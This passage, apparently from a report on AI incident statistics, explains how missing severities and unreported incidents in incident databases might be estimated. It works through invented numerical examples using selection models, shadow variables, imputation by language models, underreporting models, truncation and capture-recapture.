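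$$s = \frac{24+360w}{600}, \qquad r_S = \frac{24}{24+360w}, \qquad r_M = \frac{216}{216+360(1-w)}.$$

If every starting guess is 0.5, $w$ is 0.5 and the estimated severe share is 34%. If the starting guesses are 0.5 for $s$, 0.2 for $r_S$ and 0.6 for $r_M$, the estimated share is 44%. In both cases EM stops after one round because the updated values give the same $w$. Both answers have the highest possible likelihood, so which one the program returns depends on the starting guess.

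To get an answer that does not depend on the starting guess, the analyst has to add an assumption. Statisticians have proposed several, and an incident database offers a natural candidate for each.

### Selection models rely on the shape of the data

The economist James Heckman proposed the best-known selection model in 1979. It combines an equation for the outcome with one for whether anyone observes it. The random errors in the two equations are normally distributed and can be correlated.

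Miao and colleagues analyse a simple relative of this model. The complete values follow a normal distribution, and the chance of observing a value $y$ is

$$P(R=1 \mid y) = F(\alpha + \beta y),$$

where $F$ is a known curve that rises from 0 to 1. If $\beta$ is negative, large values tend to be missing. The information about the blanks comes from the shape of the recorded values. If the complete distribution is a symmetric bell and the recorded values have a thin upper tail, the model infers that someone withheld large values.

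Whether the parameters are identified can depend on details of $F$ that nobody could check. When $F$ is the probit curve, the cumulative normal distribution, all the parameters are identified. With the very similar logistic curve, they sometimes aren't. Suppose the complete values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the log-odds of recording a value are $y - 1.5$. The recorded values would have exactly the same distribution if the mean were 2 and the log-odds were $1.5 - y$. Larger values are more likely to be recorded under the first model and less likely under the second, so knowing the sign of $\beta$ would be enough to choose between them.

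The assumed bell shape is also essential. Miao and colleagues give an example in which the full set of values is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and larger values are more likely to be recorded. The same records would result if larger values were really more common and a random half of all values went missing.

The most promising field for this method in an incident database is the logarithm of the money lost in a fraud, but the sign of $\beta$ is uncertain. Companies have reason to withhold large losses, while journalists have reason to print them and leave out small ones. The chance of recording a loss might therefore rise with its size and then fall. Miao and colleagues extend their results to some such patterns, but they still need to assume a family of distributions for the complete losses. Nobody has seen the complete losses, and they could easily be skewed enough to bias the estimates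 from a model that assumes a bell curve.

Severity is harder still, because a field with only two values has no distributional shape to help identify what is missing. Morikawa and Kano (2014), in *Identification Problem for The Analysis of Binary Data with Non-ignorable Missing*, call binary data the most difficult case. They examined a standard model for trials that record a yes-or-no outcome over several visits while some patients drop out. At each visit after the first, the model has five parameters but the data impose only four constraints, and they proved that the model is unidentified. If each outcome depends on the two previous ones, there are six parameters and eight constraints from the third visit onwards. Those parameters are then identified, as long as the older outcome has an effect.

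An incident database could imitate this design if editors rated the severity of every incident when it first appeared and again at fixed intervals. The early ratings would have to be complete, which would be difficult because more than half of the chatbot records have no rating.

### Shadow variables

Another approach is to learn about the blanks from a shadow variable, one that is related to the hidden value but, once that value is fixed, has no influence on whether it gets recorded. *Verifiable identification condition for nonignorable nonresponse data with categorical instrumental variables* (Beppu and Morikawa, 2023) mentions a study of children's mental health in Connecticut that used the parents' report as the shadow variable.

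For chatbot incidents, the nearest equivalent may be whether the first news report mentioned a call to the emergency services. Such a mention is a rough sign of severity that predates any assessment of the harm. Suppose the 600 records divide as follows.

| Emergency call mentioned | Severe | Mild | Severity blank | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes | 18 | 54 | 138 | 210 |
| No | 6 | 162 | 222 | 390 |

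Let each record marked severe stand for $A$ severe incidents, and each record marked mild for $B$ mild ones. If the mention has no influence of its own on recording, the same $A$ and $B$ apply in both rows:

$$18A + 54B = 210, \qquad 6A + 162B = 390.$$

The solution is $A = 5$ and $B \approx 2.22$. The recording probabilities are therefore 0.2 and 0.45, and the severe share is $24 \times 5/600 = 20\%$. The 10% and 40% models no longer fit.

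The method works because severe incidents make up 25% of the known severities in the top row and under 4% in the bottom row. If the two percentages were equal, the equations could not separate $A$ from $B$. Statisticians call the general requirement completeness. Beppu and Morikawa prove that when the outcome and the shadow variable are both categorical, the model is identified if and only if completeness holds. A severity scale with five levels would need a shadow variable with at least five categories. A yes-or-no shadow variable is not enough by itself for a continuous field such as financial loss, but Beppu and Morikawa show that the model can still be identified with extra assumptions about the recording curve and the recorded losses.

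We still can't confirm from the records that the emergency call is a valid shadow variable. An analyst could instead assume that severities are MAR given the mention. She would then estimate that 25% of the 210 incidents in the top row and 3.6% of the 390 in the bottom row were severe, or 11% overall. Her model would also reproduce every count in the table.

The shadow assumption probably fails here, because an emergency call leaves police and hospital records that make the severity easier to establish. Suppose the true severe share is 20%, but mention of a call makes severity a fifth more likely to be recorded, raising the chance from 0.2 to 0.24 for severe incidents and from 0.45 to 0.54 for mild ones. The two equations would then give an estimate of about 13% instead of 20%.

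For vehicle incidents, the speed limit of the road is a better candidate. Crashes on fast roads tend to be worse, and among crashes of the same severity there is less reason for the speed limit to affect whether the record includes the severity. But only 10% of vehicle records in the invented database lack a severity, so the method is most believable for the type of incident that needs the least correction.

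### Instruments

An instrument is the opposite of a shadow variable because it affects whether a value gets recorded but is unrelated to the value itself. The terminology is not settled. Beppu and Morikawa use "instrument" for what others call a shadow variable, while Guo, Zhao and Nabi (2023) distinguish the two in *Sufficient Identification Conditions and Semiparametric Estimation under Missing Not at Random Mechanisms*.

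A database could create an instrument by assigning records to annotators at random. A diligent annotator would fill in more severities than a hurried one, but her incidents would be no more severe on average. This is not enough to identify the severe share. Two annotators supply four informative counts, two each, but there are five unknowns: the severe share and two recording probabilities for each annotator. Assuming, for example, that severity changes the odds of recording by the same factor for both annotators could reduce the unknowns to four. But Morikawa and Kano warn that having enough counts is necessary for identification and doesn't guarantee it.

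The exception is when an annotator fills in every severity, because the share of severe incidents in her records then directly estimates the true share. A patient annotator might manage this where the facts are public and the only problem is a backlog, but not where a company has never released the facts.

### No self-censoring

A field censors itself when its value affects whether it is blank, even after allowing for all the other fields. If no field does this, the data can be MNAR and still be identified. For example, incidents involving a particular developer might often lack a severity rating, and severe incidents might often lack a developer's name. Neither field censors itself, but some records lack both, so the blanks depend on missing values and MAR fails.

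Researchers represent such dependencies with arrows between the fields and the indicators of whether each is filled. According to *Monotone Missing Data* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2024), only two structures in these diagrams generally prevent identification of the whole system: self-censoring and the colluder, in which a field's value and whether it is blank both affect whether another field is blank. An annotator would create a colluder if she looked harder for the developer's name when an incident was severe, and tended to give up on the name when she could not establish the severity.

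Tikka and Karvanen found that deleting some data can make multiple imputation valid for some colluders. Suppose severities are missing completely at random, but the chance of finding a developer's name depends on both the severity and whether the annotator recorded it. Multiple imputation may then give biased results, but it becomes valid if the analyst first deletes the developer's name from every record that lacks a severity.

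This assumption is most plausible for cause-of-failure labels. An annotator who has not yet studied an incident does not know its technical cause, so the cause can hardly influence her decision to postpone labeling it. Xie, Xue and Wang (2026), in *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data*, give a similar medical example. Doctors decide whether to perform a lumbar puncture from earlier examinations and the patient's wishes, without knowing what the test would show. The assumption becomes less plausible once the annotator starts work, because an obvious cause is easier to label than an obscure one.

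The assumption is much less plausible when companies withhold severities, or when police can trace some voice-cloning tools more easily than others. In the chatbot example with no other fields, it would make $r_S$ and $r_M$ equal, which gives 10%. It would rule out, without evidence, the possibility that companies hide their worst incidents.

Some quantities may be identifiable even when the full distribution is not. Guo and colleagues study a "criss-cross" pattern of missing data. In an incident database, this could mean that whether the severity is blank depends on the developer, while whether the developer is blank depends on the severity and on whether the severity is recorded. The overall mix of incidents is then unidentified, but the distribution of severity within each developer's incidents is identified. That would be enough to compare companies, provided that a developer's identity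 did not affect its own chance of being named.

### Deep generative models with identification proofs

Recent imputation methods replace simple formulas with neural networks. They assume that a few hidden factors generate all the fields, and they train one network to model the fields' values and another to model which fields are blank. A flexible network can represent many explanations that fit the records equally well, so these methods need an identifying assumption as much as the simple ones do.

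*Identifiable Generative Models for Missing Not at Random Data Imputation* (Ma and Zhang, 2021) introduced GINA, an early attempt to provide an identification guarantee. Ma and Zhang trained the model on more than 300,000 Yahoo ratings of songs that users had picked for themselves, and tested it on 5,400 users' ratings of ten random songs each. The mean squared error was 1.259 for a comparable model that ignored why ratings were missing, 1.078 for one that modelled why they were missing but had no identification guarantee, and 1.052 for GINA. Most of the improvement came from modelling why ratings were missing, and the guarantee may have added a little.

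GINA's main limitation, according to Ma and Zhang, is that it needs auxiliary variables that are present in every record. Incident databases have some, such as the entry number and the publication date. But these variables must also help distinguish the hidden factors behind the incidents. That requirement is harder to meet, and an entry number may carry little information about those factors.

The 2026 model by Xie and colleagues does not need auxiliary variables. It assumes that whether a field is blank does not depend on that field's own value, after allowing for the other fields and a hidden factor that influences the blanks. It also requires every kind of incident to have some chance of a complete record, so a company that never publishes victim counts remains a problem.

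Xie and colleagues also tested their model where its main assumption was false, by deleting values from six public datasets in a way that included self-censoring. It still had lower errors than the competing models. They suggest that correlations between the fields helped, because a hidden value could be predicted from visible ones. On the Yahoo ratings, where self-censoring is likely, the three MNAR models they compared had nearly equal root mean squared errors of 1.181, 1.182 and 1.187.

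Another of their datasets looks more like an incident database. It has three yes-or-no fields for 9,711 HIV-positive mothers in Botswana, and only 10.5% of the records are complete. Under the new model, antiretroviral therapy had no clear association with preterm birth among women with a low immune-cell count (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.53 to 2.94). An earlier method that also assumed no self-censoring had produced a significant positive association. Because the model is identified, unlimited data would settle the answer, but 9,711 records evidently did not. Xie and colleagues used 20,000 records in their main simulations, while the AI Incident Database has less than a tenth as many incidents.

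### A condition weaker than MAR

Morikawa and colleagues study a condition they call completion-invariant missingness, under which ordinary maximum likelihood, and therefore ordinary EM, can work even when data are MNAR. Suppose we knew the true model and filled every blank with a random draw from the distribution it predicts given the visible fields. The condition holds if the completed table has the same distribution as the true complete data.

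An example adapted from their paper shows how this can happen. Half of all incidents are severe, and severity is unrelated to the other fields. A third of the records are complete, a third lack only the severity, and a third lack both the severity and the developer. Half of the incidents in the first group are severe, compared with three quarters in the second and one quarter in the third. An analyst who ignores the reasons for the blanks would assume that half of each group is severe. Her predictions for both incomplete groups would be wrong, but her overall estimate of 50% would be right because the two errors cancel.

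The condition can therefore justify an estimate of the overall severe share without justifying the values filled into particular records. It doesn't help with the chatbot example, because with only one pattern of blanks it is equivalent to MAR. Real incident records have many patterns and could in principle satisfy it, but the errors would have to cancel exactly, and nothing about how companies withhold information suggests that they would. Morikawa and colleagues provide a test of whether the data are compatible with the condition and a given model together. Data can pass this test even if the condition is false, because some distributions that violate it produce the same observed data as ones that satisfy it.

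### Language models as imputers

Language models already fill many of the blanks. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses them to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. When a report does not contain the answer, the classification is an imputation, even though nobody has written down a model of the missing data.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tracker's original two-stage procedure. The first call to a language model summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned the causes. The second rated severity using only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes. The tool also rated its confidence according to whether the reports contained enough information. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a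 human's. Some had much wider gaps, which Mylius partly attributed to sparse or inconsistent reports.

A later pilot, reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), compared eight language models with human experts. Two reviewers rated ten incidents separately and then agreed on a consensus. Their separate severity ratings had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard, and ten incidents is a very small sample. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* still describes a systematic validation study as unfinished.

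A larger study of the same design would not show how well the models handle missing facts, because the reviewers were instructed to use only the reports. If an article never mentions that a victim later died, the reviewers and the model could all give a low rating and agree perfectly. The study is a useful measure of whether a model reads an article as an expert would, but the blanks depend on what the article leaves out.

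Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from a June 2026 export of the tracker's data. Each incident had 30 severity ratings, one for each combination of ten types of harm and three routes (direct, indirect and inferred). For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated 1, which means "negligible" on the tracker's scale. Readers can't tell from the rating alone whether a report established that nobody lost much money or never discussed money.

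Treating a blank as negligible harm is reasonable for some fields. Few chatbot conversations damage the environment, so if an article doesn't mention pollution, there was probably none. Applying the same rule to the chatbot blanks, however, would give a severe share of 4%, as single imputation did. This assumes that every severe incident has its severity on record ($r_S = 1$ and $r_M = 0.375$), which is the most optimistic MNAR assumption that fits the data.

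A language model might instead fill in the usual outcome of similar incidents. That is closer to MAR, because it assumes that incidents whose reports omit the outcome resemble those whose reports state it, given the rest of the text. The model presumably learned which outcomes are usual from published accounts, so it has the same problem as EM when companies withhold their worst cases.

The choice between these assumptions affects the results. Giudici and colleagues calculated an index that is higher when more ratings are near the top of the scale. For financial harm, it was 0.306 with the direct ratings and 0.368 with the inferred ones. For environmental harm, the two values were almost identical. The tracker at least keeps the inferred ratings in separate columns and includes notes on missing information, so an analyst can turn doubtful ratings back into blanks.

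Running the model several times would not replace multiple imputation. In the June pilot, the most consistent model gave the same answer in 94% of repeated classifications on average. It could be just as consistent when rating a severity that no report mentions, and the repeated ratings would then understate the uncertainty.

Researchers could test how a model handles missing severities by taking reports that state the severity, deleting those statements and asking the model for a rating. If the ratings fell to 1, the model would be treating silence as negligible harm. If they stayed accurate on average, the model would be good at recovering severities that someone had published. The test would give no direct evidence about the severities that companies withhold, since there would be no published statement to delete.

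## Absent incidents: estimating a total from reported cases alone

An absent incident has no recorded sector, date or country from which to predict anything, and the analyst doesn't know how many incidents are absent. In the invented database, the severe share of chatbot incidents had to lie between 4% and 64%. By contrast, the total number of incidents must be at least the number recorded, but it has no upper limit.

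### One count and two unknowns

In the standard model, the number of incidents in a year, $N$, follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, the usual model for events that happen independently of one another. Each incident has the same probability $p$ of reaching the database, independently of the others. This reporting probability is written $\pi$ in the account of the six filters. The analyst sees only the $n$ reported incidents, and the other $u = N - n$ are absent.

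The probability of $n$ reported and $u$ absent incidents splits into two factors:

$$P(n, u) = \frac{e^{-\lambda p}(\lambda p)^n}{n!} \times \frac{e^{-\lambda(1-p)}\,(\lambda(1-p))^u}{u!}.$$

Bradshaw and Blei derive both factors in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024). Only the first, a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda p$, contains the observed count. A database with 1,500 records therefore supports only the estimate $\lambda p = 1{,}500$. The records could come from 3,000 incidents if half were reported, or from 30,000 if one in twenty was reported.

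The second factor does not contain $n$. For given values of $\lambda$ and $p$, the number of reported incidents carries no information about the number of absent ones, which is expected to be $\lambda(1-p)$. This gives the E-step of an EM algorithm:

$$N = n + \lambda(1-p).$$

For the M-step, the part of the complete-data log-likelihood that involves the unknowns is

$$-\lambda + N\log\lambda + n\log p + (N-n)\log(1-p).$$

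Setting its derivatives to zero gives

$$\lambda' = N, \qquad p' = \frac{n}{N}.$$

The table shows what happens with 1,500 reports and three starting guesses.

| Starting guess $(\lambda, p)$ | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| (3,000, 0.5) | (3,000, 0.5) | (3,000, 0.5) |
| (30,000, 0.05) | (30,000, 0.05) | (30,000, 0.05) |
| (10,000, 0.5) | (6,500, 0.23) | (6,500, 0.23) |

The first two guesses already satisfy $\lambda p = 1{,}500$, so EM leaves them unchanged. The third implies 5,000 reports, more than the actual 1,500. EM keeps the 5,000 absent incidents implied by that guess, adds the 1,500 actual reports, and stops at a total of 6,500. As with the unidentified severe share, all three answers fit the data equally well, and the total depends entirely on the starting guess.

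More records of the same kind don't help. Splitting the count by month or type of harm adds another $\lambda$ and $p$ for each new count. If the analyst assumes one $p$ for all types, she can estimate each type's share, but the total is as uncertain as before. Dropping the assumption that incidents are independent doesn't help either. Incidents often come in bursts, which statisticians model with a negative binomial distribution. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2019), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, note that random under-reporting of such counts leaves another negative binomial, whose mean is again $\lambda p$.

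### Poisson-logistic models

One proposed way out is to find some variables that affect how often harm happens and others that affect how often it gets reported. The Poisson-logistic model, which Winkelmann and Zimmermann proposed in 1993, has an equation for each:

$$\log\lambda_i = \alpha_0 + \alpha x_i, \qquad \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta w_i.$$

If $i$ stands for a country, $x_i$ could be the number of people who use AI there and $w_i$ the amount of technology journalism.

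Three hypothetical countries have equal AI use but low, medium and high press coverage, and the database holds 200, 500 and 800 incidents from them, respectively. Each cell below gives the true number of incidents multiplied by the reporting probability.

| Explanation | Low | Medium | High | True total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coverage raises reporting | 1,000 × 0.2 | 1,000 × 0.5 | 1,000 × 0.8 | 3,000 |
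| Coverage lowers reporting | 250 × 0.8 | 1,000 × 0.5 | 4,000 × 0.2 | 5,250 |
| Coverage raises reporting, but never above one half | 2,000 × 0.1 | 2,000 × 0.25 | 2,000 × 0.4 | 6,000 |

The first two rows both follow the Poisson-logistic equations exactly. Papadopoulos and Santos Silva showed in 2012 that every model of this type has such a mirror image, in which the reporting effect is reversed and the true numbers change to compensate. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) explain the two remedies in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*. The analyst can assume the direction of the effect, for example that more journalists mean more reports, or assume that press coverage affects reporting but is unrelated to the true number of incidents. Either assumption rules out the second row.

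Neither rules out the third. The model estimates 3,000 rather than 6,000 only because its logistic curve levels off at 1, so when the counts flatten, it assumes that nearly everything is being reported. But journalists can influence only some of the six filters, and losses at the others could keep the reporting probability below 0.5. Brennan and colleagues let the analyst set a lower ceiling, but she has to know its value.

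Variables that belong in only one of the equations are also hard to find. A large company has more users and therefore probably more incidents, but it also attracts more reporters. When Stoner and colleagues simulated data and deliberately put each variable in the wrong equation, the estimates were worse than those of a model with no such variables. They suggest leaving a variable out if there is serious doubt about where it belongs.

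Even a model that is identified in theory may need far more data than anyone has. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues with 50 observations, the 95% interval for the effect on reporting always included zero, however strong the true effect was. They also tested the model on real American statistics on injuries from interpersonal violence, which cover both people admitted to hospital and people treated without admission. They tried to estimate the total from the admissions alone, assuming that men were more likely than women to be admitted and nudging the admission probability towards 0.5. The estimated probabilities were still too high for both sexes, and their 90% intervals covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

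The estimated injury rates were still closer to the truth than those from a model that ignored the missing cases. But the researchers acknowledge that they looked at the complete data before deciding which variables to put in which equation, which someone studying AI incidents could not do.

The model did much better in a second test, on diabetes care. It scored 749 on a measure of misfit where lower is better, compared with 37,400 for ignoring the missing visits and 450 for a model fitted to the complete data. However, the researchers had nudged the average reporting probability towards its true value of 1%, so the model started with approximate information about the answer.

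### Informative priors

In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst supplies such outside knowledge by expressing her beliefs about $\lambda$ and $p$ as prior distributions, which the data then update. Bradshaw and Blei describe their priors as a "tiebreaker" between explanations that fit equally well.

A prior that expresses ignorance doesn't separate $\lambda$ from $p$. Moreno and Girón showed in 1998 that if every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior, and $\lambda$ has one of the usual vague priors, the expected number of incidents is infinite. This happens because very small values of $p$ remain possible and imply enormous totals. An informative prior avoids this, but if it is wrong, more data will never fully correct it. In the basic model, as the number of observations grows, the estimate of $\lambda p$ converges to a single value, but the posterior for $p$ converges to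 a distribution that still depends on the prior.

How well this works therefore depends on the outside evidence. Stoner and colleagues studied tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil. The World Health Organization had estimated the national detection rate at 91%, 84% and 87% in three successive years, using studies that check official registers against other records. Stoner and colleagues used these figures to set a prior for the detection rate in a typical region of between about 69% and 96%, so the correction would multiply the reported cases there by between 1.04 and 1.44. The model could then estimate how detection varied within the country. Cases were about two thirds as likely to be reported in regions where patients rarely started treatment promptly as in regions where they usually did.

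The plausible range is far wider for AI incidents. If an analyst could say only that between 1% and 50% of incidents are reported, their estimate from 1,500 records would range from 3,000 to 150,000 incidents.

Bradshaw and Blei's own study is closer to AI incidents, because most of the cases it covers go unreported. US colleges have to publish how many sexual assaults students report to them. The published total rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, which could mean more assaults or more willingness to report them. Bradshaw and Blei took their priors from a national survey that asks people about crimes, including those not reported to the police. They estimated that the share of assaults reported rose from 17.3% to 24.2%, while the number of assaults stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 per 1,000 students. They concluded that increased reporting was the more likely explanation.

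The prior favours that conclusion because it allows the underlying rate of assault at a college to vary by only about 10% in a typical year, but the reporting rate by roughly 40%. This makes a rise in reports easier to explain as a change in reporting. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that true reporting rates were up to 75% lower than the survey suggested. The estimated number of assaults changed with the prior, as expected, but the conclusion about the trend stayed the same. However, these tests changed only the typical reporting rate, so they don't show how much the estimated trend depends on the assumed yearly variation.

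Testing the model on held-out reports cannot show whether its estimated total is right. Bradshaw and Blei held out about a fifth of the records and found that the model reproduced their main features. This is a useful check on $\lambda p$, but two models with the same $\lambda p$ would pass it equally well even if their totals differed tenfold.

The model also assumes that each case is reported independently. When Bradshaw and Blei simulated cases whose reporting was even slightly correlated, the model tended to overestimate the true number. AI incident reports probably violate the independence assumption badly. Reporters look for other chatbot deaths after a story about one. A single editor's search of the Kosovo press added a cluster of records to the AI Incident Database.

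Models of infectious disease can sometimes estimate the reporting rate without an informative prior, because each case can cause later ones. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, show that missing cases weaken the correlation between one week's count and the next. In a simple model, the mean, variance and week-to-week correlation of the reports are enough to determine the reporting rate, but after modest changes to the model they may not be. Some AI harms also spread by imitation, such as a successful voice-cloning scam, but a widely read article about the scam also prompts other victims to come forward. The correlation between successive weeks would then reflect the spread of reporting as well as the spread of harm.

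### Presence-only data in ecology

Ecologists have argued over the same problem for years. Museum collections and public sightings record where people found a species, but not where it was absent. To compensate, ecologists add a background sample of locations from the whole landscape, without knowing whether the species lives there.

Ward, Hastie and colleagues fitted such data with EM in *Presence-Only Data and the EM Algorithm* (2009). The E-step estimates the probability that the species is present at each background location. The M-step refits a logistic model of presence to the known and estimated presences, adjusting for how the sample was collected. On records of fish in New Zealand rivers, this method did better than treating every background location as an absence, which is a common shortcut. But Ward and colleagues also proved that the data cannot determine the species' overall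 prevalence without an unrealistic restriction on the model, and they strongly recommended using an estimate of it from another source.

For AI incidents, the recorded cases would be the presences, and the background would be a random sample of AI systems in use. Suppose half of the sampled systems are in hospitals and half in banks, but hospitals account for 80% of the recorded incidents. If hospital and bank incidents are equally likely to be reported, a hospital system is four times as likely as a bank system to cause an incident. The data don't determine the actual risks, which would be 16% for hospitals and 4% for banks if 10% of all systems cause an incident, but 1.6% and 0.4% if only 1% do. EM would keep whichever overall rate it started with. If hospital incidents were twice as likely to be reported as bank incidents, the estimated ratio would also be wrong, because the true ratio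 would be two to one.

Royle and colleagues claimed in 2012 that presence-only data could reveal a species' overall prevalence. Hastie and Fithian objected the next year, in *Inference from Presence-Only Data; the Ongoing Controversy*, that this requires unjustified assumptions. The information about prevalence comes from the assumed shape of the logistic curve, as in the example of the three countries. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (Fithian and Hastie, 2012) had argued for modelling the density of sightings instead, which shows where a species is relatively common but not how many there are. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone, in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, propose a new way to estimate the absolute probability, but they too consider the problem ill-defined without an additional assumption.

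Relative risks would still be valuable for AI, but estimating them requires a background sample of AI use, which incident databases don't contain.

### A known reporting threshold

Banks have an easier version of the problem. They record operational losses, from causes such as fraud, human error and computer failure, only if they exceed a minimum size. In 2004 the cut-off was roughly \$10,000 for a bank's own records and \$1 million for databases that pool losses from outside the bank. Statisticians call such data truncated because smaller losses never enter the records.

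*A Note on the Estimation of the Frequency and Severity Distribution* (Chernobai, Menn and colleagues, 2004) sets out an EM algorithm for this case. It resembles the one that failed above, except that the reporting probability is no longer a free parameter. It equals the share of losses above the threshold, which the sizes of the recorded losses help to estimate. Each round uses the current size distribution to estimate how many losses fell below the threshold and how large they were, then re-estimates the total and the size distribution with those losses included.

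An example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a register of AI-assisted fraud contains every loss above \$100,000 and none below. It holds 1,500 cases, which exceed the threshold by \$200,000 on average. Assume also that losses follow an exponential distribution, in which the average excess over any threshold equals the overall mean. The mean loss is then \$200,000, and the share of losses above the threshold is

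$$p = e^{-100{,}000/200{,}000} \approx 0.61.$$

About 39% of cases are therefore missing, and the estimated total is $1{,}500/0.607 \approx 2{,}470$. If EM starts with 1,500 incidents and a mean loss of \$300,000, the average of the recorded cases, its estimates of the total rise to 1,925, then 2,147, then 2,274, and eventually settle at about 2,470. Other starting guesses lead to the same total, unlike in the basic model.

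The answer depends on the exponential assumption. The other distributions below also give an average excess of \$200,000, but their heavier tails make very large losses more common.

| Assumed distribution of losses | Chance that a loss exceeds $x$ dollars | Share missing | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Exponential | $e^{-x/200{,}000}$ | 39% | 2,470 |
| Shifted Pareto, moderate tail | $(1 + x/300{,}000)^{-3}$ | 58% | 3,560 |
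| Shifted Pareto, heavy tail | $(1 + x/100{,}000)^{-2}$ | 75% | 6,000 |
| Pareto with a minimum loss of \$10,000 | $(x/10{,}000)^{-1.5}$ | 97% | 47,400 |

With 1,500 cases, an analyst could rule out some of these by checking how many losses ran into the millions, but she could not check whether the curve that fits best above \$100,000 also holds below it. If small frauds were twice as common as the exponential curve predicts, the register would be the same, but the true total would be about 3,450. This uncertainty matters less to a bank than to someone counting incidents, because the bank mainly wants to know how much money to hold against rare, very large losses.

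Even with a fixed threshold, fitting these models has had mixed results in practice. Banks often assume that losses are lognormal, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. *Estimation of Truncated Data Samples in Operational Risk Modeling* describes failures to fit truncated distributions by maximum likelihood, often because the likelihood surface is nearly flat. In simulations with small samples, Zhou, Giacometti and colleagues (2014) found that a Bayesian method gave much more reliable estimates than maximum likelihood. The economist Marco Bee found that EM had better properties than a standard optimisation routine on truncated lognormal losses. EM can help a program find the peak of the likelihood, but if the peak is nearly flat, many parameter values still fit the data almost equally well.

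News coverage has no fixed threshold. A newspaper may cover a \$5,000 scam because the victim is famous or the trick is new, and miss a \$5 million loss that a company settles quietly. Editors also lose interest in a type of fraud once it becomes familiar, so the size needed for coverage changes. The method also assumes that every case above the threshold is on record. If only half of the large losses reached the register, regardless of size, the true total would be about 4,950 instead of 2,470. The recorded sizes would have the same distribution in either case, so they could not be used to separate $\lambda$ from $p$, even above the threshold.

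The method is better suited to a compulsory register with a clear cut-off and reliable enforcement. A regulator could make the estimate more reliable by also requiring companies to report how many incidents fell below the cut-off, without details. Chernobai and colleagues allow for losses that a bank has counted but not measured, and such a count would replace much of the guesswork about the curve below the cut-off.

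### Incidents with no chance of being reported

Every correction so far requires positivity, the condition that each kind of incident has a reporting probability above zero. The reason is easiest to see if the reporting probabilities are known exactly. The analyst can then give each record a weight of $1/p$, where $p$ is the reporting probability for that kind of incident, so a record with a reporting probability of one in ten stands for ten incidents. In the earlier example of two equally common kinds, the 531 records of kind A would each have a weight of about 1.9 and the 47 records of kind B a weight of about 21.4, giving an estimate of about 1,000 incidents of each kind.

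Now add 1,000 incidents of kind C, in which a credit-scoring model wrongly rejects people who never learn that a model was involved. If nobody can detect these cases, their reporting probability is zero and they leave no records to weight. In general, the weighted total has the expected value

$$E\left[\sum_{\text{records}} \frac{1}{p}\right] = \sum_{k:\,p_k>0} \lambda_k,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the expected number of incidents of kind $k$. The sum on the right leaves out every kind with $p_k = 0$, whether it contains ten incidents or ten million.

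EM doesn't recover kind C either. Suppose it starts from 1,000 incidents and a reporting probability of 0.5, and there are no reports. It keeps the 500 incidents expected to be absent and changes the reporting probability to zero, after which the estimate stays at 500. Starting from 10,000 incidents instead would give 5,000.

A Poisson-logistic model can hide the difficulty because a logistic curve never reaches zero. The software assigns a positive reporting probability to every kind of incident, including kinds that nobody could ever report, and calculates a total for them by extrapolating from incidents people noticed.

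A broad category can also hide incidents that have no chance of being reported. Suppose "credit decisions" covers 1,000 incidents that applicants can discover, half of which reach the database, and 1,000 that nobody can discover. The average reporting probability is 0.25. If the analyst knew that figure, perhaps from an audit of lenders' own files, she could multiply the 500 records by four and get the right total of 2,000. But all 2,000 would resemble the discoverable cases. If those mostly involved applicants who could afford a lawyer, so would the incidents in the corrected database, even if the undiscoverable ones mostly harmed people who couldn't.

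Reporting probabilities just above zero satisfy positivity but make the estimate unstable. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reported, the database will contain none of them in about 37% of years. The weighted estimate is 1,000 in a year with one record and 2,000 in a year with two.

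## Comparing several databases to count what all of them missed

A single list of incidents can't show how many it missed, but a second list can serve as a check. If AIM contained half of the incidents in AIID, one might guess that it contained half of all incidents. Statisticians call this capture-recapture. It dates to at least 1787, according to *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, and became popular more than a century later among ecologists, who mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

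Suppose the first list has $n_1$ incidents, the second has $n_2$, and $m$ are on both. The first list then contains a share $m/n_2$ of the incidents on the second. If it contains the same share of all $N$ incidents, then $n_1/N = m/n_2$, and the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one database lists 1,000 incidents, another lists 800, and 200 appear in both, the estimated total is 4,000. Together they list 1,600 different incidents, so about 2,400 would be missing from both.

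### Four premises, tested on AIID, AIM and AIAAIC

The formula needs a closed population, correct matching, independent lists and equal catchability.

A closed population stays the same while both lists are compiled. An analyst can come close by considering only incidents from one past year. She also has to drop AIM's hazards and AIAAIC's controversies, because a database hasn't missed an event that its rules exclude. The year can't be too recent. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three databases in *Whose Risks Count?*. Where they knew both dates, the database's date for an incident came a median of 117 days after the harm began.

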